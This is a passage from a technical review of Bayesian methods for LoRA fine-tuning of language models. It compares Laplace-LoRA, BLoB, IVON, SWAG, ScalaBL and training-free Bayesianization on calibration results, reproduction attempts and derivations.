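Because the prior determines so much of the variance, the method needs a good value of λ. Yang and colleagues choose the λ that maximises the model evidence p(D), the probability of the training answers averaged over all adapters that the prior allows. The Laplace approximation turns this integral into a formula. If fᵢ are the eigenvalues of F, which measure the curvature along its separate directions, then

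log p(D) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − (λ/2)‖θ̂‖² − ½ Σᵢ log(1 + fᵢ/λ)

The first term measures how well the trained adapter fits the data. The second penalises a prior so narrow that it makes the trained weights implausible, and the third penalises a prior so wide that it spreads its probability over many adapters that don't fit the data.

In the one-weight example, retraining for each λ gives a log-evidence of −7.56 at λ = 0.01, −6.18 at λ = 1 and −6.90 at λ = 100, so λ = 1 is the best of the three. Laplace-LoRA keeps θ̂ and F fixed and takes 100 gradient steps on λ without retraining. The procedure needs no validation set, which helps when there are only a few hundred examples.

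Setting the derivative of the formula to zero shows what determines the result:

λ‖θ̂‖² = Σᵢ fᵢ/(fᵢ + λ)

Each term on the right is close to 1 for a direction that the data determine well and close to 0 for one that the prior mostly determines, so the sum effectively counts the well-determined directions. The chosen λ is this count divided by the squared size of the trained weights. An overconfident adapter may have low curvature and large weights, both of which lower λ and widen the posterior. The squared size also includes what remains of A's random initial values, which carry no information about the task.

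The derivation also assumes that θ̂ is the peak of the posterior, but the adapters that Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay could at best reach the peak of the likelihood. In the one-weight example, training without the prior gives θ̂ = 1.39. Applying the Laplace formula at that value with λ = 1 gives a Gaussian with mean 1.39 and standard deviation 0.62, instead of the 0.90 and 0.57 obtained at the posterior peak.

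*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) tests how much this matters by comparing the λ that maximises the evidence with a separate estimate available before fine-tuning. When LoRA was trained without a prior, maximising the evidence gave values orders of magnitude below that estimate. When training included the prior, the values were close to the estimate, and the resulting NLL and calibration matched those of the paper's own method. The evidence formula can therefore work for adapters if training includes the prior.

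### Results on Llama 2 7B

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on six question-answering tasks, with training sets of 640 to about 9,400 questions, and tested on each task's public validation split. They trained for 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Their main comparison uses the 5,000-step checkpoint as a rough substitute for early stopping, because they had no separate validation set for choosing when to stop. They report that the full method usually improved calibration at the other checkpoints too.

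On the small Winogrande set, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE from 31.2% to 2.1% and the NLL from 3.15 to 0.60. Accuracy barely changed, from 67.4% to 67.3%. The table gives the ECE in percent for all six tasks. The "last layer" variant applies the approximation only to the LoRA weights of the output layer, and the "diagonal" variant ignores all correlations between weights.

| Task | Trained adapter | Ensemble of three | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, diagonal | Laplace, KFAC |
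|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 11.6 | 2.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 31.0 | 21.9 | 18.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 16.6 | 5.4 |
| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 17.2 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 2.1 |

The KFAC version also reduced the NLL on every task, for example from 3.28 to 0.88 on ARC-Challenge. The gain was smallest on BoolQ, which has the largest training set. There the NLL fell only from 0.35 to 0.34. Averaging three checkpoints from a single training run did slightly better on BoolQ, with an ECE of 1.2% and an NLL of 0.33.

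On the small Winogrande set, a model that gave the same answers as Laplace-LoRA but always stated 67% confidence would have an NLL of 0.63, only slightly worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60. On the medium set, constant confidence equal to the accuracy would give 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63. Most of the improvement on these two tasks therefore seems to come from lowering confidence overall rather than from identifying the harder questions. On ARC-Challenge, constant confidence with the remainder split equally among the other options would give 1.03. Laplace-LoRA's 0.88 is clearly better, so its probabilities there carry information about individual questions.

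Accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Laplace-LoRA keeps the trained weights as its posterior mean, so a large gain was unlikely, though *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* criticises it for not producing one.

The results were less consistent on RoBERTa-base, a much smaller language model, where Monte Carlo dropout had a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA on three of six text-classification tasks.

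### Why the simpler versions did worse

In other applications, researchers often restrict the Laplace approximation to the last layer because this takes little compute. To find out why the last-layer version helped so little here, Yang and colleagues measured how much each part of the network contributed to the variance of the logits. Under the full method, almost all of the variance came from the earlier layers. With λ chosen using the evidence, the last-layer version gave the logits far less variance than the full version.

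The last-layer version worked better when Yang and colleagues chose λ to minimize NLL on held-out data. A small enough λ can produce any amount of variance from a single layer. They point out that the resulting posterior differs greatly from what Bayesian inference implies, because most of the uncertainty it attributes to the last layer arises in earlier layers.

Yang and colleagues found no conclusive trend when they applied the approximation to 8, 16, 24 or all of the layers, though using more than 8 usually improved the NLL. On the small Winogrande set, the ECE was 6.4%, 2.8%, 2.0% and 2.1%, respectively. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE was lowest with 8 layers, at 3.6%, compared with 7.4% for all of them.

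The diagonal version gave worse calibration than the trained adapter on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ. It also lowered accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 66.3% to 63.2%. As the toy adapter suggests, this may be because a diagonal Gaussian gives the sum of n weights about n times the correct variance when the data constrain only that sum and the prior is weak. The factor is two for two weights, but it could be much larger for a real adapter, which has millions.

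Yang and colleagues conclude that modelling the correlations with KFAC is important, but their own results make this less certain. When they trained on 80% of the data and used the other 20% to choose λ, the diagonal version's NLL was within 0.01 of the KFAC version's on all six tasks. The diagonal posterior may therefore be adequate with a suitable λ, and the failure may come from using the evidence to choose λ when the curvature estimate is this crude.

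### Overcorrection

A method can also worsen calibration by lowering confidence too far. ECE does not show whether predictions are overconfident or underconfident, but overconfident predictions can add at most the error rate to it, because confidence cannot exceed 100%. The diagonal version was 86.1% accurate on BoolQ, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.9 points of its 17.0% ECE. Some of its predictions must therefore have been underconfident.

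The KFAC version had the same problem when Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mistral 7B. The ECE fell from 22.0% to 8.2% on the small Winogrande set, but rose from 8.5% to 21.6% on ARC-Easy and from 16.1% to 21.8% on ARC-Challenge. Accuracy on ARC-Easy was 89.4%, so at least half of the 21.6% came from underconfidence. The NLL still improved on both ARC tasks, since it penalises confident errors more than underconfident correct answers. The ECE on these tasks also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 7 to 8 points.

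### Attempts to reproduce the results

Two other groups ran Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2 7B as a baseline. Wang and colleagues wrote their own implementation for *BLoB*. In *C-LoRA*, Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025) used the code that Yang and colleagues released, but held out 20% of the training data for validation. The table compares the ECE, in percent, that each group measured for Laplace-LoRA.

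| Task | Yang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Rahmati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 2.1 | 4.2 | 11.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.4 | 16.3 | 30.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 5.4 | 33.3 | 45.9 |
| Winogrande, medium | 7.4 | 7.4 | 10.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.4 | 8.7 | 35.7 |
| BoolQ | 2.1 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

Wang and colleagues came close to the original results on four tasks and got a lower NLL on OpenBookQA, 0.52 compared with 0.65. But on ARC-Easy, accuracy fell from 86.6% for the MAP adapter to 80.1% with Laplace-LoRA, and the ECE rose from 12.1% to 33.3%. On ARC-Challenge, training failed under the settings they used for every other task. They got the figure in the table only after setting dropout to 0.1, lowering the learning rate to 0.00005 and stopping at 5,000 of 10,000 steps. They note that this gave Laplace-LoRA an advantage over the other methods, which had no task-specific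 settings.

Rahmati and colleagues obtained worse calibration than the original on all six tasks. Their ECE was also higher with the Laplace step than for the trained adapter alone on ARC-Easy, OpenBookQA and BoolQ, and about the same on ARC-Challenge (30.5% with the step and 30.6% without it).

The worst of these failures involve underconfidence. In the ARC-Easy run by Wang and colleagues, 80% of answers were right, so overconfidence can explain at most 20 of the 33.3 points of calibration error. If every confidence bin was underconfident, the average confidence was about 47%. On the same assumption, the average confidence in the run by Rahmati and colleagues was 39%, with 85% accuracy. The posterior was therefore too wide for these tasks, although both groups used the method to reduce overconfidence.

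Rahmati and colleagues suggest that suboptimal MAP solutions may have degraded the approximation. "Suboptimal" cannot simply mean inaccurate here, because their trained adapter reached 81.6% on OpenBookQA, compared with 78.7% in the original experiment, and accuracy fell to 77.5% only with Laplace-LoRA. Wang and colleagues argue more generally that fitting the mean first and the variance afterwards inevitably gives a suboptimal posterior, because the variance doesn't influence which weights training selects.

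Too small a λ would also explain the underconfidence. Both groups generally trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, twice the original rate, which could produce larger weights and lower curvature, both of which would lower the λ that maximises the evidence. This explanation agrees with the results in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, but it is a conjecture for these runs. The partial recovery on ARC-Challenge does not settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues changed the dropout, the learning rate and the stopping point together.

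## How can means and variances be learned during fine-tuning?

Variational inference learns the mean and variance of every adapter weight together during fine-tuning, so the uncertainty can influence the learned means. The Laplace approximation instead adds variances after ordinary training has fixed the adapter's weights.

### The variational objective

Variational inference first picks a simple family of distributions. For adapters, this is usually a Gaussian q(θ) with one mean μ and one standard deviation σ per weight and no correlations. Training then looks for the member of the family closest to the true posterior, as measured by the KL divergence. Bayes' rule splits that divergence into three parts:

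KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ | D)] = log p(D) − E_q[log p(D | θ)] + KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]

The first part is unknown, but it does not depend on q. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to maximising

E_q[log p(D | θ)] − KL[q(θ) ‖ p(θ)]

This quantity is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it can never exceed log p(D). Its first term is high when adapters drawn from q fit the training answers. With that term alone, the best q would put all its probability on a single maximum likelihood adapter and have no variance. The second term penalizes q for differing from the prior, which keeps the variance above zero.

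In the one-weight example, where A was right on eight of ten questions, the best Gaussian has mean 0.94 and standard deviation 0.58. The Laplace approximation gave 0.90 and 0.57. At the variational optimum, each weight satisfies

1/σ² = 1/σp² + E_q[curvature of −log p(D | θ)]

where σp is the prior standard deviation. Laplace measures the curvature only at the peak, whereas the variational solution averages it over the whole region that q covers. If the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic, this makes no difference, and a variational Gaussian without correlations has the same variances as a diagonal Laplace approximation. It then has the same flaw, too much variance in directions that combine many weights. Variational training has one remedy that Laplace lacks, since it can move the means to a region where the loss tolerates the noise.

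### How gradients reach the variances

Each run of the model gives the loss at one particular setting of the weights, but training needs to know how the average loss changes with σ. The reparameterisation trick solves this by writing each weight as

θ = μ + σε

where ε is a draw from a standard normal distribution. If g is the gradient of the loss at the sampled weight, the chain rule gives a gradient of g for μ and gε for σ.

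Multiplying the gradient by ε and averaging over many draws gives information about the loss's curvature. If the loss has slope b and curvature h at μ, the gradient at the sampled weight is b + hσε, and its product with ε averages to hσ. A sharply curved loss therefore pushes σ down. The KL term contributes σ/σp² − 1/σ, which pushes σ up as long as σ is below σp. The two contributions cancel when 1/σ² = h + 1/σp², which agrees with the formula above.

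Blundell and colleagues combined this trick with the variational objective in Bayes by Backprop, the older variational method that did poorly on the small Winogrande set. BLoB keeps that method's basic scheme but changes several details.

### One training step of BLoB

BLoB stores a matrix of means M and a matrix of standard deviations Ω, both the same shape as A. Each step of the algorithm that Wang and colleagues describe works as follows:

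1. Draw a matrix E of standard normal noise.
2. Compute A = M + Ω ∘ E, where ∘ multiplies matching entries, and run a batch of questions through the adapted model.
3. Backpropagate the loss on the correct answers to M, Ω and B.
4. Add the gradient of the KL term and update all three matrices.

One noise draw per step is enough because the gradient it gives is correct on average and the errors tend to cancel over thousands of steps.

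B has no noise because noise would destabilise early training. When Wang and colleagues gave B the same initial noise and prior as A, the loss became undefined on every dataset. Training worked once they scaled down B's noise, but the NLL on the small Winogrande set was then 0.80, compared with 0.63 when only A was random.

**The KL term.** For Gaussians, the divergence from the prior has an exact formula, so it needs no sampling. Up to a constant, it is

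KL = Σᵢⱼ [ (Mᵢⱼ² + Ωᵢⱼ²) / (2σp²) − ln Ωᵢⱼ ]

The part with M is ordinary weight decay. The part with Ω is smallest when Ω equals σp, and Wang and colleagues set σp to 0.2.

Standard deviations must stay positive, so training adjusts an unconstrained number and converts it to a positive one. Bayes by Backprop uses the softplus function, σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), while BLoB squares the number, Ω = G². The entries of Ω start between 0.00125 and 0.0025, about 80 to 160 times below the prior standard deviation σp, and have only 5,000 steps to grow. When σ is small, a step on the KL term multiplies σ by a nearly constant factor close to one with softplus, but adds a nearly constant amount with the square. In a simulation without data, starting from σ = 0.01 with σp = 1, softplus needed almost 100,000 steps to converge and the square about 5,000.

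If all the questions in a batch use the same noise, their gradients share the same random error. Flipout, an existing technique that Wang and colleagues adapted to LoRA, varies the noise between questions by flipping signs. For each question, it draws a vector s with one random sign per input and a vector t with one random sign per row of A, then uses the noise (Ω ∘ E) ∘ tsᵀ. The flipped noise has the same distribution as the original because a Gaussian with mean zero is symmetric. The noise for different questions is uncorrelated but has the same magnitudes.

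### Does BLoB learn a posterior?

The ELBO includes the KL term once per pass through the training data. With M batches per pass, batch i gets a share λᵢ of the term, and the shares should sum to one. Wang and colleagues double the share from each batch to the next, so that the adapter fits the data first and the KL term takes effect later. Their printed formula, 2^i/(2^M − 1), gives shares that sum to two, probably because the exponent is off by one. If the schedule spanned the 160 four-question batches of the small Winogrande set, the last ten batches would carry 99.9% of the KL term, and the rest of the pass would be almost pure maximum likelihood training.

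A second adjustment changes the length of the schedule. For a dataset of L questions, the KL term completes its cycle after 100·L^(π/8) questions, which is about 1,260 for the small Winogrande set (640 questions) and about 3,640 for BoolQ (9,427 questions). In terms of the ELBO, each Winogrande question therefore counts about twice and each BoolQ question about 0.4 times.

The two terms also have separate optimisers. AdamW, the standard optimiser for fine-tuning, optimises the likelihood term and rescales its gradients, while plain gradient descent optimises the KL term. The balance between data and prior therefore depends on two learning rates as well as σp. When Wang and colleagues varied σp from 0.05 to 0.25, they scaled the KL learning rate along with it, so the resulting trade-off between accuracy and calibration cannot be attributed to the prior alone.

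These changes make training faster and more stable, but they weaken the claim that BLoB finds the Gaussian closest to the posterior under its stated prior. It is safer to regard the result as a noise distribution shaped by the variational objective, with its value depending on how well the model predicts when using it.

### Results on Llama 2 7B

Wang and colleagues trained for 5,000 steps on the same six question-answering tasks as Yang and colleagues. The table compares an ordinary MLE adapter with BLoB's mean network, which sets A = M without noise, and with BLoB's predictions averaged over ten weight samples.

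| Task | ECE: MLE | Mean network | Ten samples | NLL: MLE | Mean network | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 29.8 | 20.6 | 9.4 | 3.17 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 | 20.6 | 9.6 | 2.85 | 1.19 | 0.78 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 | 9.4 | 3.6 | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Winogrande, medium | 20.6 | 11.2 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6 | 8.4 | 3.8 | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
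| BoolQ | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The mean network's advantage over MLE comes from training with noise and the KL penalty, and the further gain with ten samples comes from averaging. On every task except BoolQ, where the NLL barely changed, this training accounts for roughly three quarters or more of the reduction in NLL. It accounts for only about 40% to 50% of the reduction in ECE. This is probably because a few extremely confident errors dominate the NLL of an overfitted adapter, and noisy training already prevents many of them. Averaging then lowers confidence more generally.

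Averaging samples also lowered accuracy somewhat. On the small Winogrande set, the mean network answered 70.9% of questions correctly, compared with 66.3% for an average of five samples and 69.1% for ten. Across all six tasks, mean accuracy was 78.7% for the mean network, 77.6% for ten samples and 77.7% for MLE.

On Winogrande, BLoB reached 69.1% accuracy and an NLL of 0.63. A model with the same accuracy that always assigned 69% probability to its chosen answer would have a slightly better NLL of 0.62, so BLoB's probabilities are of little use for telling which Winogrande questions are hard. They are more informative on ARC-Challenge, where BLoB's NLL was 0.78 and a model with the same accuracy but constant confidence would have an NLL of 0.96.

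Shorter training also removes much of the overconfidence. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with double the learning rate and five passes through each dataset, which is 800 steps on the small Winogrande set. On that set, the MLE adapter's NLL was 0.82 instead of 3.17, with nearly the same accuracy. BLoB with ten samples still did better, at 0.65, but the gap shrank from 2.54 to 0.17.

### IVON: variances from the optimiser

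AdamW tracks the typical size of each weight's gradient and uses it to scale the steps. IVON, the variational optimiser that Shen and colleagues used to train GPT-2, tracks an estimate h of each weight's curvature instead. It obtains h from gradients at randomly perturbed weights, using the reparameterisation trick. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, applied it to both A and B. The variance of each weight follows directly from quantities that the optimiser already stores:

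σ² = 1 / (n(h + δ))

Here h is the curvature of the average loss, δ is the weight decay and n is the effective number of training examples. When n is the true number, the formula gives the balance between curvature and prior derived above. A larger n gives a narrower distribution, known as a colder posterior, and makes training more stable. Cong and colleagues advise setting n as low as possible while keeping training stable, so the width of the posterior again depends partly on tuning. Sampling and updating added less than 1% to training time per step.

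### SWAG: variances from the path of training

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) keeps training at a fairly high constant learning rate, so the weights wander around a good region, and averages snapshots taken along the way. SWAG, the Gaussian version, also uses the spread of the snapshots. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, applied it to LoRA with the covariance

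Σ = ½ [ diag(s²) + DDᵀ / (K − 1) ]

where s² holds the variance of each weight across the snapshots, and the columns of D are the last K snapshots' deviations from the running average. Unlike BLoB's Gaussian, this one includes some correlations. But the formula contains no likelihood or prior. The spread depends on the learning rate, which Onal and colleagues set to half the maximum used in ordinary fine-tuning after trying many schedules.

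On OpenBookQA with Llama 2 7B, the ordinary adapter reached 77.9% accuracy and an NLL of 0.68. Averaging the snapshots raised accuracy to 81.2% but worsened the NLL to 1.00. Drawing 15 samples from the Gaussian improved calibration, with an NLL of 0.60 and 81.9% accuracy. Combining five SWAG runs gave 82.8% accuracy and an NLL of 0.49, but required five times as much training.

The next table gives six-task averages from two comparisons. Cong and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, and *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* tested the newer Llama 3.2 3B. Rows marked "sampled" average over ten weight samples.

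| Method | 7B: accuracy | ECE | NLL | 3B: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 76.1 | 21.8 | 2.24 | 79.5 | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 75.7 | 7.3 | 0.65 | 79.2 | 8.2 | 0.55 |
| SWA | 77.2 | 13.1 | 0.73 | – | – | – |
| SWAG, sampled | 77.2 | 8.1 | 0.60 | – | – | – |
| BLoB, mean network | – | – | – | 80.1 | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, sampled | – | – | – | 78.4 | 5.4 | 0.52 |
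| IVON, mean network | 78.9 | 17.2 | 1.60 | 80.8 | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON, sampled | 77.8 | 10.6 | 1.11 | 80.7 | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON had the best accuracy on both models, but its probabilities were worse than those of the other Bayesian methods. On the small and medium Winogrande sets with the 7B model, its NLL was 2.25 and 2.16 even with ten samples, far above the 0.69 from guessing. A posterior that is too narrow would explain this. The 3B results are better, but there the 10% of adapter weights with the highest variance were set to zero after training. This pruning improved calibration by itself, so the gain over AdamW does not come from variational training alone.

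SWA lowered the NLL in this comparison but raised it in the experiments by Onal and colleagues. The difference may come from the starting point. On OpenBookQA, Cong and colleagues' ordinary adapter was badly overconfident, with an NLL of 1.54, so it had more room to improve than one with an NLL of 0.68. Researchers still use SWAG and IVON as baselines, for example in *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026).

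### Does joint training beat a posterior fitted afterwards?

The 3B comparison only weakly supports Wang and colleagues' argument against fitting the variances after the means. BLoB's average NLL was 0.52 and Laplace's was 0.55, but Laplace's was lower on both Winogrande sets and BLoB's was lower on the other four tasks. IVON also learns means and variances jointly, and its NLL was higher than Laplace's on both models.

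A more direct test keeps BLoB's means and replaces its learned variances. In *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) take a finished adapter and search for the largest noise level that changes its NLL on the training data by no more than 0.3%. One number sets the noise for the whole adapter. They apply the search to ordinary adapters and to BLoB's means on Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the NLL averaged over the six tasks.

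| Means from | No noise | One searched noise level | BLoB's learned variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLE training | 0.73 | 0.55 | – |
| BLoB | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The single noise level worked as well as the variances BLoB learned for each weight. On the small Winogrande set it did slightly better, with an NLL of 0.55 compared with 0.58. The means mattered much more, since the same search gave an NLL of 0.55 with ordinary means and 0.39 with BLoB's. Joint training therefore seems to help mainly by finding means that tolerate noise. But part of the gap may come from the search rule. An overfitted adapter has a very low training loss, so a tolerance of 0.3% of that loss allows little noise, and Shi and colleagues note that such adapters can usually take a larger tolerance.

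Samplawski and colleagues, a separate group, ran a newer test on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. With the 8B model on ARC-Challenge, BLoB had an NLL of 0.26 and an ECE of 3.0%, compared with 0.85 and 42.9% for Laplace. Laplace also lowered accuracy to 87.9%, from 91.2% for the MLE adapter. Laplace's poor results here resemble the underconfidence other groups found when they reran Laplace-LoRA, so they may reflect a badly chosen λ more than a general weakness of fitting the posterior after fine-tuning. With the 4B model and only 160 Winogrande questions, Laplace had a lower NLL than BLoB, 0.65 compared with 0.72.

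Joint training can also fail because the noise stops the adapter from learning, which cannot happen when the variances are fitted later. With the 0.6B model on the small Winogrande set, BLoB answered 50.1% of questions correctly, which is chance level, while the MLE adapter reached 57.4%. BLoB's ECE was only 1.6%, because its confidence was about 50% throughout. With 10,234 training questions, its accuracy rose to 58.1%, close to the MLE adapter's 58.8%. Wang and colleagues had seen a milder version of this failure with RoBERTa-base, where BLoB lowered accuracy on BoolQ from 77.7% to 75.5%. They suspected that the model was too small and underfitted. Samplawski and colleagues kept the original BLoB settings for every model size, so less noise or a weaker KL penalty might prevent the failure.

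## Which simpler or more flexible distributions over adapter weights work?

A distribution over adapter weights can be far simpler than BLoB's and still give similar calibration. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 8, BLoB learns 32,768 standard deviations, while ScalaBL learns eight. Training-free Bayesianization (TFB) searches for a single noise level for the whole model. Other methods are more flexible and allow skewed distributions, on-off switches or noise that changes with the question.

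### ScalaBL: one random factor per component

At rank 8, the LoRA update BA is a sum of eight components, each of which is a column of B multiplied by a row of A. ScalaBL multiplies each component by its own random factor:

W = W₀ + B diag(s) A

s = s_μ + s_σ ∘ ε

Here s is a vector of eight factors, s_μ and s_σ hold their means and standard deviations, and ε is standard normal noise. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* derives this form from the SVD of A, A = U diag(s) V. Training can absorb U into B, and V then replaces A. A and B remain ordinary trained matrices, while s_μ and s_σ are learned with the variational objective.

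If a factor has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, most weight samples give that component between 60% and 140% of its average strength. Sampling never changes a component's direction, and an input that A maps to zero gets no noise. The prior on s is a standard Gaussian, but B can compensate for any rescaling of s, so the width of this prior means as little as it does in BLoB. ScalaBL also multiplies the KL term by at most 0.1, which weakens the prior further.

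The adapter covers 57 matrices in Qwen2.5 7B. BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters to ordinary LoRA, while ScalaBL adds 912, which is eight means and eight standard deviations per matrix. The table shows averages over the same six question-answering tasks as before, with ten weight samples for BLoB and ScalaBL.

| Method | 7B: accuracy | ECE | NLL | 32B: accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
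| MLE | 87.9 | 10.1 | 0.88 | 93.1 | 5.1 | 0.38 |
| Ensemble of three | 88.2 | 9.0 | 0.60 | 93.3 | 4.1 | 0.26 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 86.6 | 15.5 | 0.47 | – | – | – |
| BLoB | 88.0 | 3.7 | 0.29 | 92.6 | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6 | 4.0 | 0.30 | 92.4 | 4.4 | 0.27 |

On the 7B model, ScalaBL came close to BLoB on every task, even though only 456 of its numbers are random and nearly 3.8 million entries of A and B have no uncertainty. Good calibration more likely arises because noise during training prevents extreme fits and averaging over samples lowers confidence, whichever weights are noisy. If it required a realistic description of which adapter weights the data leave uncertain, removing the uncertainty from 99.99% of them should have done serious damage.

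Eight factors are not always enough, though. On the small Winogrande set with the 32B model, ScalaBL had an NLL of 0.65 and an ECE of 10.9%, compared with 0.44 and 7.5% for BLoB. The MLE adapter was most overconfident on this task, with an NLL of 1.08, which left the most room for improvement. On the other tasks, the 32B model was already fairly well calibrated, and three independently trained adapters did about as well as either Bayesian method.

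The diagonal matrix between B and A can be replaced with a full 8 × 8 matrix. In a weight sample, the off-diagonal entries let each row of A affect the output through columns of B other than the one paired with it. The Laplace method in *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces*, described earlier, uses such a matrix, which is small enough that the method can keep every correlation between its entries. As with the diagonal matrix, the uncertainty covers only weight changes that the trained A and B can produce.

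### TFB: one noise level for the whole model

TFB starts from a finished adapter and adds noise without any further training. The same noise in every entry of A would have an uneven effect, because B amplifies some directions more than others. Shi and colleagues therefore rewrite the adapter with the SVD of B:

B = U diag(d) Vᵀ

B′ = U diag(d), A′ = VᵀA

B′A′ equals BA, so the adapter computes the same function. Each entry in row i of A′ then gets Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ/dᵢ.

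Suppose B has singular values d = (2, 0.5) and σ is 0.01. The noise is 0.005 in the first row of A′ and 0.02 in the second. B′ multiplies the first row by 2 and the second by 0.5, so both contribute noise of size 0.01 to the full weight matrix. Equal noise of 0.01 in both rows would contribute 0.02 and 0.005 to that matrix.

The full matrix W therefore has covariance σ²(I ⊗ UUᵀ), so the noise is equal in every direction that B can reach and zero elsewhere. (The theorem as printed replaces UUᵀ with a block of ones on the diagonal, which is correct only after rotating the coordinates.) Because UUᵀ depends only on the directions that B can reach, all pairs (BR, R⁻¹A) that give the same model also give the same distribution over W. A Gaussian with fixed noise on the entries of A lacks this property.

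To choose σ, TFB needs an anchor set, which is a collection of questions similar to the training data. Shi and colleagues use 500 training questions and search between 0.001 and 0.015:

1. Measure the adapter's loss on the anchor set without noise.
2. Set σ to the midpoint of the interval, at first 0.008, and measure the average loss with noise.
3. If the loss has changed by less than 0.3%, make the midpoint the new lower end. Otherwise, make it the new upper end.
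4. Repeat from step 2, for five rounds in all.

After five rounds, the search interval is about 0.0004 wide. The search settled on noise levels between 0.0038 and 0.0045 for ordinary MLE adapters and between 0.0052 and 0.0063 for BLoB's means. On each task, BLoB's means tolerated 16% to 66% more noise. This is direct evidence that training with noise moves the weights to a region where the loss changes less.

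The anchor questions are labelled with the adapter's own answers rather than the correct ones, so the search measures how easily noise disturbs those answers. The search can therefore use unlabelled questions, and anchor sets drawn from the test questions gave nearly the same results. On ARC-Easy, varying the size of the anchor set from 100 to 2,000 questions made no clear difference.

### Results of TFB on Llama 3.1 8B

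As described above, TFB with BLoB's means matched BLoB's average NLL. The two methods also had similar expected calibration error (in percent) on these four tasks.

| Task | MLE adapter | MLE with TFB | BLoB's means | BLoB's means with TFB | BLoB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Winogrande, medium | 13.8 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
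| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

On the small Winogrande set, TFB lowered the ECE of BLoB's means from 15.4% to 8.2%. Average accuracy over the six tasks was about the same without noise (85.6%) and with it (85.8%). TFB removed only roughly a quarter of an ordinary MLE adapter's calibration error on these tasks, compared with about half or more for BLoB's means.

The shape of the noise matters little. Shi and colleagues repeated the search with equal noise on every entry of A, and then with equal noise on every entry of W. With BLoB's means, the average ECE was 4.7% and 5.3% respectively, compared with 4.4% for the version that divides by the singular values. The average NLL was between 0.39 and 0.40 in all three cases. The two equal-noise versions lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point relative to the means without noise.

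Even the location of the noise had little effect in one test. For an adapter trained on all six tasks together, TFB lowered the ECE from 4.7% to 1.1%, and adding the same level of noise to the last layer alone also gave 1.1%. By contrast, Yang and colleagues had found that a Laplace approximation did much worse for the last layer alone than for the full adapter. But the combined training set has more than 20,000 questions, and TFB lowered the MLE adapter's NLL only from 0.35 to 0.34. The MLE adapter had little overconfidence to correct, so this test is weaker evidence about small training sets.

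### Is the searched noise level a Bayesian posterior?

Shi and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to a form of variational inference under certain conditions. Let L(σ) be the average loss per question when the noise level is σ. The theorem assumes that L is convex for small σ and that the prior standard deviation σp lies above that range. For every λ > 0 there is then a loss limit for which the largest permitted σ also minimises

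L(σ) + λ · KL[q(W) ‖ p(W)]

With λ = 1/n, where n is the number of training questions, this is the ordinary variational objective with its sign reversed and divided by n. The proof rests on the formula for the KL divergence. With P random weights,

KL = (P/2) · [σ²/σp² − 1 − ln(σ²/σp²)]

This expression falls as σ rises towards σp, so the largest noise that the loss limit permits also gives the smallest divergence.

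The theorem centres the prior on the already trained weights. This does not affect the choice of σ, although it appears to use the data twice. Centring the prior on the pretrained weights W₀ instead would add ‖BA‖²/(2σp²) to the divergence, a term that does not contain σ. A more serious limitation is that the theorem holds the means fixed. Full variational inference would also adjust them, and the gap between ordinary means and BLoB's suggests that adjusting the means matters more than the noise level.

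The tolerance is harder to defend. For small σ, the loss is approximately L(0) + ½hσ², where h is a constant that measures curvature. If σ is much smaller than σp, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

½hσ² = λP/2

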